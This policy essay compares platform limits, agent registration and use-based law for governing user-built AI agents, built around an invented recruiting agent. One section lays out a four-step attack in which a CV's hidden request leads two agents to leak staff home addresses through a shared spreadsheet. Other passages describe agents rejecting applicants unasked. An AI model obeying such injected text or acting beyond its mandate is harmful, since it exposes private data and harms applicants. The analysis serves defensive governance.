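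The rule also blocks 21,180 agents that have only two of the three ingredients. They combine private data with an outbound channel but read nothing an outsider could have written. One such agent might e-mail the staff rota to everyone on Monday mornings. In all, the rule blocks 27% of the combinations that lacked at least one ingredient.

Makers can build far fewer agents if the platform requires every connector to belong to one of two groups. If the administrator puts private and harmless connectors in one group, and untrusted and outbound ones in the other, makers can build only 6,370 agents. Putting the six outbound connectors in a group by themselves raises the number to 42,510, but an agent with an outbound connector could then only send things, because it would have nothing to read.

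Real connectors are also harder to sort than the invented ones. A mailbox connector can supply all three ingredients alone, since the mail may also be private, so a rule about mixing connectors cannot separate them. The administrator would need to split the connector, for instance by letting agents read mail and draft replies but not send them.

Willison (2025) popularised a name for this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned users about it. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that independent researchers found it in 98% of the 100 commercial and publicly available agents they scored in 2026. A strict rule against the combination would have excluded nearly every agent in that sample. Administrators who adopt such a rule can expect many requests for exceptions, including the recruiter's.

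### How two agents can defeat the rule

Rather than ask for an exception, the recruiter might split the agent in two. One agent reads the personnel files and writes its findings into a shared spreadsheet. The other reads the spreadsheet and the jobs mailbox and sends the e-mails. The administrator classified the spreadsheet connector as harmless, so each agent complies with the rule and the platform accepts both. The recruiter is only trying to get the lookups and e-mails working again.

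An applicant could still attack the pair:

1. The applicant sends a CV with a hidden request for the home addresses of the finance staff.
2. The mail agent reads the CV and copies the request into the spreadsheet, as if it were a name to check.
3. The personnel agent finds the new row, looks up the addresses and writes them in the next column.
4. The mail agent reads the addresses and sends them to the applicant.

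Together, the two agents have the private data, untrusted content and outbound channel that the rule forbids a single agent from combining. The spreadsheet held nothing private when the administrator sorted the connectors into groups, and it stayed in the same group after the first agent wrote private data in it. The attack works only if both agents follow the applicant's instructions, so it is less likely to succeed than an attack on one agent. But both agents may well run on the same model, and a request that works on one has a fair chance of working on the other.

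Agents that belong to different people can leak data in much the same way. *WeClawArena* (2026) is a test environment in which each user has an agent and the agents have to work together. In one scenario, a group's agents discuss a trade while each protects its owner's private strategy, and an attacker tries to get an agent to disclose its owner's strategy. The attack can succeed even if that agent has no outbound connector, because the agent can reveal the strategy in ordinary conversation with the other agents.

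The administrator could close the gap by treating any two agents that can write to the same place as one agent. The platform would then block a pair in which one agent has access to personnel files and the other can send mail. But staff in most companies share drives, calendars and chat channels, so this rule would combine a large share of the agents into one agent with every connector, and the platform would block them all.

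Tracking the data is more promising. Microsoft limits which connectors can work with data that has particular sensitivity labels, and allows confidential data only in suitable storage. If the personnel records had such a label and kept it in the spreadsheet, the platform could stop the mail agent from reading them. But the personnel agent may write its own sentence about an applicant instead of copying the record. The platform then has to label that sentence by its source, which the wording may not show.

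### Limits that nobody sets

All of this depends on an administrator having changed the default settings. Many platforms ship with most features switched on, because a new customer who finds an empty connector menu may conclude that the product does not work. Low-code tools had the same problem before agent builders existed.

FedRAMP's rules deal with only part of this. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires vendors to explain how to configure their top-level administrative accounts securely and what the security settings available only to those accounts do. It recommends secure defaults but does not require them, and the recommendation covers only administrator and other privileged accounts. The recruiter has no such account. A vendor could do everything the guide requires and recommends here and still let each ordinary user connect an agent to every system that user can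 reach.

The rules leave the agency responsible for reviewing the vendor's guide and setting the relevant options. Defenders of platform limits can fairly reply that this is a small job compared with reviewing agents, and that one competent administrator can correct a bad default for the whole organisation in an afternoon. But until someone corrects it, a careless administrator can leave every agent without limits, whereas a careless reviewer of individual agents lets through only some bad ones.

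### Limits that cannot see the purpose

Even a careful administrator can't tell what an agent is for from the connectors, data and accounts they work with. Suppose two agents in the recruiter's company can access only the folder of CVs and the job description. One drafts interview questions for each applicant, and the other decides which applicants get an interview. Both have the same connectors, environment and sharing settings, and both would pass a mixing rule because neither can send anything, even though only the second can keep an applicant from getting the job.

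Supporters of product approval can answer that they never promised to deal with this. OMB's policy leaves privacy and other legal duties with each agency, and employers must obey employment law whatever software they use. Supporters can also point out that the platform stores each agent's instructions, so a second model could read them and flag any agent that appears to rank job applicants. Today's models would probably recognise such an agent even if the recruiter never used the word "rank".

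Such a check would be worth having, but somebody would first have to decide which purposes matter and what should happen when the model finds one. It would also miss agents whose instructions don't state a purpose. A colleague in the purchasing department might build an agent that compares any set of documents with a list of criteria, use it for suppliers' bids, and share it. If the recruiter then gives it 400 CVs and a job description, the agent ranks applicants, although its maker never mentioned applicants, in the instructions or elsewhere.

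## The case for registering and reviewing each agent

Anyone who read the instructions of the recruiter's agent would see within minutes that it ranks job applicants, reads personnel files, writes to strangers and signs in as the recruiter. Settings for the whole platform cannot bring these facts together. Supporters of agent-level oversight add that each agent has a maker who can answer for it. An administrator can also switch off one agent without taking the office assistant away from everyone else.

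Supporters of registering and reviewing each agent often compare agents with employees. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI.) An insider has legitimate access to important systems, but can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. Companies already give such people an identity, limit their privileges and log what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model and an authorised person able to stop it mid-task.

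His post is mostly about models and barely covers individual agents. But in November he told an audience in Sydney that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026). Microsoft sells software that provides these things.

The comparison with employees is imperfect. Two employees rarely make the same mistake at the same time, but a thousand agents with separate identities may all run on one model and follow the same hidden instruction. Nadella's own answer is that no important outcome should depend on a single model. But a maker who picks from the platform's menu may not have much choice of models.

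Researchers proposed agent IDs before most of these products existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests a unique identifier that links an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) describes IDs as most warranted where a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting real people. The recruiter's agent does the latter, contacting 400 people.

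### What registration changes

If the recruiter's agent had its own identity, it would no longer appear in the personnel system's log under the recruiter's name. The log could record that the agent had opened a file on behalf of a particular colleague.

Microsoft's registry, part of a product called Agent 365, lists each agent's data sources and the actions it can take. Administrators can block or delete an agent there, or give it a new owner when the old one leaves.

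The agent also needs credentials, which prove to other systems that it is allowed access. The quickest kind to set up is an API key, a long password for software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the institute's website, warns that such keys often give broad access to anyone who obtains them. A safer credential gives narrow access and expires soon. The recruiter's agent could have one that only allows it to look up dates of employment and expires after an hour. A hidden instruction in a CV could still make the model request someone's home address, but the personnel system would deny the request.

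When something goes wrong, the company can revoke the agent's identity. The personnel system then blocks the agent while the recruiter keeps working. If the two share a login, the personnel system has to block both or neither.

Logs matter most after an incident. Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did, according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

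However, giving an agent a separate identity does not solve the problem of borrowed access. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, offers a rule of thumb that people should not grant an agent more access than they have themselves. This rule would still let the recruiter pass on access to the personnel files. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not easily handle agents that act for several people with different permissions.

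### NIST's identity project

The US government has mostly asked questions so far. In a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, using commercially available technology. It would cover five areas:

- telling agents apart from people
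- deciding what each agent may do
- linking an agent to the user it acts for
- logging its actions
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

Most of the standards on the paper's list, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, are older than today's agents. OAuth lets a program act in another system for a user without learning the user's password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software. SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems at once, so a company could use it to withdraw an agent's access everywhere.

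Some of the paper's questions are central to agent-level review. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. They ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. A reviewer who looks at the recruiter's agent before its first run would need answers to the last two.

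The project excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them. For now, it also excludes agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation. Many of the simpler agents on GenAI.mil would therefore fall outside its scope, but the recruiter's agent would be a typical example of what it covers.

NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November. NIST has since released a summary of the responses. The announcement still called the demonstration project "planned", and the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description among the upcoming steps.

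The post on NIST's website draws on the comments and is firmer than the concept paper. It says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, and reports that companies and identity vendors agree. It also warns against asking people to approve every step, because they learn to click "allow" without reading.

### Tiered approval at Microsoft

NIST's project concerns what an agent can access and who is behind it. Whether the agent should exist at all is a separate decision, which at Microsoft depends on risk. The company has about 200,000 employees and more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents, according to *How Microsoft Does IT*, a presentation by three members of its IT organisation (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026).

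They sort agents into four colours. Green agents get automatic approval. Makers can publish yellow agents during the review, but amber agents only after it finishes. Red agents need a special exception. The colour depends on the agent's data, its actions, whose identity it uses, its security, its legal and privacy implications, and whether its purpose is sensitive.

*Copilot Studio Governance for Public Sector* (Wallace and McLendon, 2026) recommends that Microsoft's government customers use a similar scheme. The maker fills in a form with the agent's purpose, audience, sensitivity and tools. Makers approve low-risk agents themselves, while agents that act on behalf of users or reach restricted data need sign-off from IT or security staff. Tools whose actions cannot be undone must ask for confirmation first. The recruiter's agent would need sign-off on both grounds and would have to ask before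 sending each e-mail.

Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, but in practice the rule varies with risk. The company doesn't enforce ownership of simple agents without files or actions, since little can go wrong if someone else takes them over, and it deletes those whose makers have left. If a simple agent contains files, the company asks for a second owner when the maker first shares it. An agent in a maker's personal workspace disappears with the workspace when the maker leaves.

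These presentations describe how the schemes should work, but neither gives the share of agents in each tier or the number that reviewers reject. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), the company's long-term aim is for its building tools to make agents almost self-governing, which would leave less to review.

### Who does what under Singapore's framework

Singapore has gone further than NIST in setting out who should do the work. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the government's framework for AI agents in January, and the government revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

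IMDA divides the duties inside an organisation among four groups. The last column applies this division to the recruiter's company.

| Group | Main duties | For the recruiter's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data access | Senior management |
| Product team | Set requirements, build, test and monitor the agent, teach its users | The recruiter |
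| Cybersecurity team | Set baseline safeguards, attack agents to find weaknesses | Security staff, if they know the agent exists |
| Users | Follow policies, attend training, report problems | The recruiter and three colleagues |

The framework's product team consists of people such as engineers and product managers. When a recruiter builds an agent with an agent builder, the team's duties fall to the recruiter, who has never written a test plan and has 400 applications to get through. IMDA offers its division of duties as an illustration, so a company could move testing and monitoring to a central team, but that team would then have to test and monitor every agent that users build.

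The framework also advises companies to settle security and data protection in their contracts with suppliers, and to ask for features such as separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of every tool it uses. If a supplier cannot provide them, IMDA suggests finding another product or keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

One of the framework's case studies is X0PA, which sells agents that score and rank job applicants but requires a human to decide who is shortlisted and who is finally selected. It also trains recruiters to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career. The recruiter's home-made agent does much the same job but invites and rejects applicants without human approval. A reviewer who knew of the X0PA case could ask for the same two checkpoints, which would probably take the recruiter an afternoon to add.

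### The cost of reviewing 103,000 agents

At the pace at which users built agents on GenAI.mil, reviewers would have to keep up with 103,000 new agents in five weeks. Spending half an hour on each would take 51,500 hours, or about 258 reviewers working 40 hours a week.

Tiered approval can make this cheaper. If makers approve 95% of agents themselves and the other 5% get a thorough four-hour review, the work falls to 20,600 hours. The saving depends heavily on how many agents need the longer review:

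| Policy | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes for every agent | 51,500 | 258 |
| 4 hours for 5% | 20,600 | 103 |
| 4 hours for 12.5% | 51,500 | 258 |
| 4 hours for 40% | 164,800 | 824 |

If more than 12.5% of agents go to IT, tiered approval takes more time than a short look at every agent. A rule that sends IT every agent acting on behalf of a user could easily pass that point, because it would cover any agent that opens its user's mailbox. One of IMDA's case studies offers a rough comparison with Dayos, a software company that lets an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos judged that 60% of the requests were safe to automate fully, while the other 40% need an engineer's approval or are closed to the agent. These figures cover requests rather than agents, but they suggest that 5% may be optimistic.

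Even 258 reviewers are few for a department with three million personnel. The half-hour reviews would average just under three minutes for each of the 1.1 million sessions in which people had used the agents, and a useful agent probably saves more time than that. Finding reviewers is harder than paying them, because a good reviewer of the recruiter's agent has to understand connectors, privacy and employment law.

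A company could also save time by reviewing an agent only once its maker shares it, since many agents are hardly ever used. But the recruiter's agent can send a wrongful rejection on its first day, before the recruiter has shared it with any colleague. Waiting is safer for agents that cannot send messages to anyone except their maker.

A half-hour review gives limited assurance. The reviewer can read the agent's instructions, check its permissions and ask why it needs personnel files, but a few tests will probably miss a fault that appears once in a hundred runs. Reviewers also tire. IMDA suggests monitoring the people who approve an agent's actions by tracking how often they refuse and how quickly they respond, since a low refusal rate may mean that they have stopped checking. The same measures would suit people who approve the agents themselves.

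### When an edited or copied agent is a new one

These figures count each agent once, but makers keep changing their agents. Suppose the recruiter adds an instruction to prefer recent graduates. The owner, connectors and permissions stay the same, so the registry entry hardly changes, but the agent now disadvantages older applicants, which may be unlawful.

IMDA recommends grading changes by risk and gives "prompt refinements" as an example of a minor change that may get a lighter review. That suits a professional product in which the prompt is one part among many, but the prompt is most of the program in the recruiter's agent. Wallace and McLendon propose a stricter rule, under which a co-owner would check every change to a published agent and record it in a log. However, the co-owner will often be another recruiter, who may agree with the change. Software can detect that the text has changed,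 and a language model could read each edit and flag those that affect who gets an interview.

When a vendor replaces the model on its platform, every agent there changes on the same day, even if no maker has edited one. IMDA lists model updates among the material changes that may require a full review. At half an hour per agent, GenAI.mil's reviewers would have another 51,500 hours of work. A company would have to test a sample of agents on the new model and accept some risk for the rest.

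Copies raise the opposite problem. If the three colleagues each copy the agent for their own vacancies, the company has four agents with the same instructions but different owners, job descriptions and permissions. A copy owned by someone who can open executives' files could do more damage than the original. It makes sense to review the shared instructions once and check the permissions for every copy.

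Some agents last only minutes. Chan proposed attaching IDs to instances of an AI system, such as one chat session. On GenAI.mil that would have meant 1.1 million IDs instead of 103,000. That is too many to review individually, but individual review would be unnecessary if each ID pointed to a reviewed design. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company that commented on NIST's paper, would tie an agent's identity to the environment it runs in and to what it may do there. NIST's post adds that short-lived agents need equally short-lived credentials.

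An agent may also create other agents. The recruiter's agent, for example, could start 400 helpers, one for each CV, and no person would have built any of them directly. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes IDs that link such sub-agents to the agent that started them. These links matter because an agent could split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. IMDA likewise allows an agent's identity to depend on a supervising agent, though it notes that today's authentication systems work poorly when agents create further agents. A review of the original agent can cover its helpers only if they can never have more access than it has.

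Linking everything to an ID also creates risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and the people behind them.

### Whether makers can rate their own agents

Tiered approval relies on sending the right agents to review. In the scheme Wallace and McLendon recommend, the maker rates the agent's sensitivity. A recruiter who builds an agent gains from a low rating, because a self-approved agent can start work at once. An honest recruiter could also rate the agent too low, by describing it as help with hiring paperwork and forgetting that personnel files contain sick leave records.

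Much of the rating does not need the maker's opinion. The platform already records which connectors an agent has, whether it can send data outside the company and whose login it uses. A company can calculate a minimum rating from these facts and let the maker raise it but not lower it. The recruiter's agent would then go to review regardless of the answers on the form. Only the agent's purpose has to come from the maker or somebody who reads the instructions.

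Checking a sample would show how well self-approval works. Suppose 5% of the 103,000 agents are risky, which is 5,150 agents, and makers wrongly approve a fifth of those themselves. Then 1,030 of the 98,880 self-approved agents would be risky. Reviewers who examined 300 self-approved agents at random would expect to find about three risky ones, with only a 4% chance of finding none. At half an hour each, this would take 150 hours, less than one reviewer's time for the five weeks. Every two weeks, Dayos similarly has someone audit a selection of the IT requests its agent handles alone.

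The company would learn from the sample that its makers' ratings were unreliable. It would not find the other thousand or so agents, which would keep running until somebody tightened the rule and sorted them again.

### Automatic registration and what it proves

Supporters reasonably reply to the arithmetic that registration need not take anybody's time, because a platform can create the entry when the maker saves the agent. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026), Microsoft's registry automatically records an agent's owner, the tool that built it, its status and its intended users, and helps administrators find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. Microsoft's IT staff still check the list and sort out discrepancies with the product teams. The service costs $15 per user per month, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *Governed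 agents are here*, so a company with 10,000 users would pay $1.8 million a year.

The list covers only agents that the registry can detect. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that customers would be able to use separate security tools to find agents running on their staff's Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw, a popular agent, and adding others later. According to NIST's post, agents on people's own machines make a central list hard to maintain. The recruiter's agent would appear on the list because it runs inside the office assistant. If the company made registration slow or unpleasant, the recruiter might build the next agent on a laptop instead.

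Even an unreviewed registry is useful for the agents it covers. An administrator can use it to block every agent that has a leaking connector, including those that have not used the connector yet and so do not appear in the logs. The administrator can also search for agents that combine private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel, without waiting for their makers to report them. Microsoft offers a map of how agents relate to each other, which might reveal some pairs that pass data between them. A pair that communicates only through a shared spreadsheet would be harder to spot, since neither agent calls the other.

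An automatic entry shows that the agent exists, what permissions it had when the platform last checked, and who owns it, but not whether the owner understands the agent or anyone else has looked at it. Every field in the recruiter's entry could be correct even if the agent was marking applicants down for sick leave.

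## The case for rules that follow the use

The worst likely result of the purchasing department using its document-comparing agent on suppliers' bids is a poor contract, but the same agent can keep people out of a job when the recruiter gives it 400 CVs. Its instructions, connectors, permissions and owner are the same in both cases, so its registry entry does not change and it stays within every platform limit. Supporters of use-level oversight conclude that duties should depend on what people use an agent for and whom the result affects.

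*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. The two may have the same design, but the EU's AI Act puts the CV screener in its high-risk class, with a long list of duties, and subjects the note-taker only to transparency rules. An agent's duties depend on the field in which it works, what it does to other systems, and whose rights it affects.

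Rules that follow the use also save effort, because most uses affect nobody's rights. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the AI Act, that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. The estimate predates agent builders, but an agent that answers questions about dress and appearance would still be in the 85%. Discrimination law has long worked in a similar way. An employer who rejects applicants because of their age breaks the same rule whether an agent or a manager sorted the applications.

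### High-impact uses in the US government

Suppose again that the recruiter works for a federal agency. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets duties for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum protects access to employment, among other interests.

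The recruiter's agent easily meets this test, since it turns down 390 people by itself. If the recruiter read every CV, chose the ten best applicants and had the agent write only the letters, the agent would probably not be high-impact, even with the same connectors and permissions.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put risk management practices in place for high-impact uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) shows what these involve. For each high-impact use in full operation, an agency must report:

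- whether it tested the AI before deployment and assessed its likely impact
- whether there was an independent review
- whether it monitors performance, security, privacy and civil rights
- whether the people who operate the AI get regular training
- whether a fail-safe limits the risk of significant harm
- whether the people affected can appeal
- how it consulted users and the public

The appeal is the most important of these for an applicant whom the agent marked down for sick leave, because a person would have to review the application. Platform limits and registries protect the organisation's data and systems, but they give outsiders no way to object.

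An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it.

### Where a user-built agent falls in the inventory

Most agencies also have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, and the 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. The Defense Department is exempt, and its staff built more than 28 times as many agents on GenAI.mil. The two figures need not match, since one use case can cover many agents, but an inventory that listed every agent separately would be much longer.

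In its guidance, OMB calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every instance of commercial off-the-shelf AI, and lists 20 common uses that an agency can report once for all its offices. The list includes sorting incoming e-mail, searching the agency's own information and drafting messages. The recruiter's agent does all three. An official who described the agent step by step could match almost every step except the ranking to a use on the list.

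The shortcut does not apply to high-impact uses, which agencies must report individually, so the recruiter's agent should have its own entry, with answers about testing and appeals. But somebody first has to recognise it as high-impact, and it is unclear who would. The recruiter may never see the inventory form. The officials who compile the inventory know that the agency has an office assistant, and could reasonably report it under drafting and search. Applicants who receive a refusal do not know that an agent chose to send it.

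The reporting schedule makes the agent easier to miss. The 2025 reports were due on 22 December, so an agent built in January 2026 might not appear in a report for nearly a year, although OMB encourages agencies to keep their public inventories up to date between reports. The inventory covers uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or retired, and a use counts as retired only if the agency listed it the year before. If the recruiter builds an agent in February for one vacancy and deletes it in October, it would fit none of these categories in December.

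Once a use is in the inventory, outsiders can examine it. An agency may not leave an entry out of the public version merely to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law. If the agency is unsure whether to report a use, it should report it. The agency also states on the form whether the use has an ATO. The recruiter's agency could perhaps answer yes, because the agent runs under the platform's ATO, even though the official who signed that ATO had never heard of the agent.

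The Defense Department is exempt from listing its uses, but if it waives a safeguard for a high-impact use, it has to report the waiver.

### Intended purpose in European law

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. A system's intended purpose decides its class, and regulators identify that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must work out the class before selling the system or putting it into service.

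The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the European Commission reads these rules. The consultation ran until 23 July, and in September the Commission's website still described the guidelines as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

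Under the draft, the recruiter could add a human decision before each rejection, as X0PA does, and the agent would still be high-risk, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. Ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

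The draft also covers arrangements like the recruiter's pair of agents, which gets around a platform's mixing rule. The European Commission would assess the pair as a single system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A rule about the use is harder to escape by rearranging the software, as long as someone knows what the two agents are doing together.

### From a CV filter to an agent that drifts into hiring

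CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) tests the law on invented recruiting cases. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or comments. All three may benefit from a lenient reading of the Act, though Daniel Schnurr, who wrote the paper, takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

In the simplest case, a retailer buys a product that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor, as the provider, has assessed the product for that purpose. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.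 Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system, which needs a new assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the product for all its vacancies, or raise the weight of one criterion and lower the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Changing these settings doesn't alter the code or training data, but it can change who gets an interview. The classification depends partly on how broadly the vendor defined the product in its original assessment, so customers have more room to change settings if the vendor planned for many of them.

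In another case, a company uses a general-purpose AI system that was not sold for hiring to build a tool that takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. CERRE concludes that the company has done this, even though it made no technical change to the general-purpose system.

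The recruiter's agent does the same work and also sends the refusals, so it most likely has the same status. The main difference is that CERRE's company decided to build its recruiting tool, whereas one employee built the agent. The Act defines a deployer as the party under whose authority people use a system, which points to the employer rather than the recruiter. The employer may therefore have become the provider of a high-risk AI system without any manager knowing.

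CERRE then considers a case with no purpose-built tool. A company gives all its staff a general assistant, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs. Some also ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees, but they still screen and rank the candidates themselves. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. Even a summary can lose a candidate an interview if it leaves out a degree.

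The last case is an agent that moves into hiring by itself. The vendor adds planning and tools to the general assistant, and the company connects the assistant to its internal systems. Suppose a manager tells it to clear an inbox, and it finds twelve unsolicited job applications there, judges nine of them weak, and declines them. Nine people have lost their chance of a job, although the manager wanted an empty inbox and the vendor never mentioned hiring.

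CERRE calls Article 25(1)(c) "not well-suited" to such a system because the purpose emerges from what the agent does, while the article is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose. This objection seems right. The manager changed the assistant's purpose only if giving a broad instruction counts as choosing everything the agent might do to carry it out. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on whether the agent's provider or the organisation in which it acts should be responsible.

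In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes its own regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary". The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Who is responsible for the recruiter's agent

The answer also depends on how the vendor presents the office assistant. Under the draft guidelines, a vendor gives a system a high-risk purpose if it presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. According to the European Commission, excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or advertising promote them. A vendor whose contract forbids use in hiring could not rely on that contract if its demonstration showed a recruiter ranking CVs with the assistant.

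In the view of the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the user defines the intended purpose of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT by deciding what to do with it. This view fits the draft only where the vendor has excluded hiring from the tool's stated purpose.

The vendor's description also affects how much help the employer gets. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the text with the EU's 2026 amendments, which state what the original provider must do for a new one. The table applies the draft guidelines and the article to the recruiter's agent.

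| How the vendor describes the office assistant | Likely provider of the high-risk system | What the vendor owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for almost any work, with no consistent exclusion of hiring | The vendor, unless the agent is a substantial modification | A provider's normal duties, including instructions for use |
| For limited purposes that do not include hiring, with no ban on changing them | The employer | Technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
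| Not to be changed into a high-risk system | The employer | No duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) |

Vendors have an incentive to choose the last description because it moves the provider's duties to the customer and releases the vendor from helping with them. Another part of the article requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give. It makes no exception for vendors that have banned high-risk uses, but CERRE considers it unclear whether the requirement would apply to those vendors.

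An employer that becomes a provider needs a risk management system, technical documentation, logs and data quality controls. It must also register the agent in an EU database and assess whether the agent conforms to the Act. For most hiring systems the provider can do this assessment itself, but it still needs evidence about how the model behaves, which the vendor is much better placed to supply. An employer in the last row of the table may have to test the agent from the outside.

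### When behaviour changes after the assessment

Even a careful assessment describes an agent only at one moment. Nannini and colleagues examine "behavioural drift", changes in what an agent does while it is in use. Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned for and documented in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. Other changes may be, and the boundary is hard to draw for an agent.

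Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent whose drift can be traced might still meet them. For example, if the vendor replaces the model behind the recruiter's agent, the agent might begin to mark applicants down for gaps in employment. An employer that keeps a fixed set of old CVs and ranks them again after each model change would probably notice the difference. Without such tests and records, the employer cannot show that the agent it assessed still behaves as it did. On this reading, the Act would still allow agents in hiring but would exclude many that makers build in an afternoon and never test again.

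The paper advises providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. An agent registry could supply much of this information, so even rules that follow the use need someone to keep track of the agents. But a registry does not normally record who an agent affects, and the recruiter's agent affects 400 people outside the company.

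### When the European duties begin

These high-risk duties do not bind employers yet. They were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

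The Act also exempts many systems that were in service before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer might argue that an old agent is exempt, at least until somebody edits it. The argument would be weaker for a public authority, which has to make such systems comply by August 2030.

Other laws apply in the meantime. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, which may well include automatic rejections. Discrimination law also applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

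### Uses that change without notice

The most practical objection to use-level rules is that a new use may begin without anyone noticing, as when the recruiter borrows the purchasing agent. Vendors are unlikely to find out. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a customer to tell the original provider about a change of purpose, and notes that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

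Supporters can reply that an organisation should look for uses by starting from its decisions instead of its agents. Suppose a company has 5,000 agents and 15 processes in which it makes important decisions about individual people, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Spending half an hour on every agent would take 2,500 hours, while a two-hour conversation with the person in charge of each process would take 30 hours in total. The company could ask the head of recruitment how the team got from 400 applications to ten interviews, which it cannot learn from the platform's settings.

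This would probably find the recruiter's agent and the purchasing agent too, if the recruiter were using it for CVs. But it depends on the head of recruitment knowing how the team works and being willing to say so. It would also miss the assistant that declined nine applications while clearing an inbox, because the manager did not think of that as hiring. An annual conversation is also no better timed than OMB's inventory.

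Small changes can also add up. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to check whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. A company could do the same for the ways its staff use an agent. A recruiter might have an agent summarise CVs, then score them, then send refusals to the lowest-scoring applicants. Each step may seem small to the recruiter, but after the last one the agent decides who is rejected.

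### Makers who do not know the law

A recruiter probably knows that rejecting someone because of age is unlawful, but is less likely to know what Annex III of the AI Act contains, or that writing a paragraph of instructions could make the employer a provider. CERRE recommends that guidance on modifications be usable by engineering and product teams as well as lawyers, but most makers belong to none of these groups.

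Supporters of these rules can reply that makers don't need to be experts, because the legal duties fall on the organisation, which can turn the legal test into a question that makers understand. For example, the agent builder could include a question about whether the agent will help decide if someone gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The recruiter can answer that without having read the Act, and if the answer is yes, the agent would be referred to someone who has read it.

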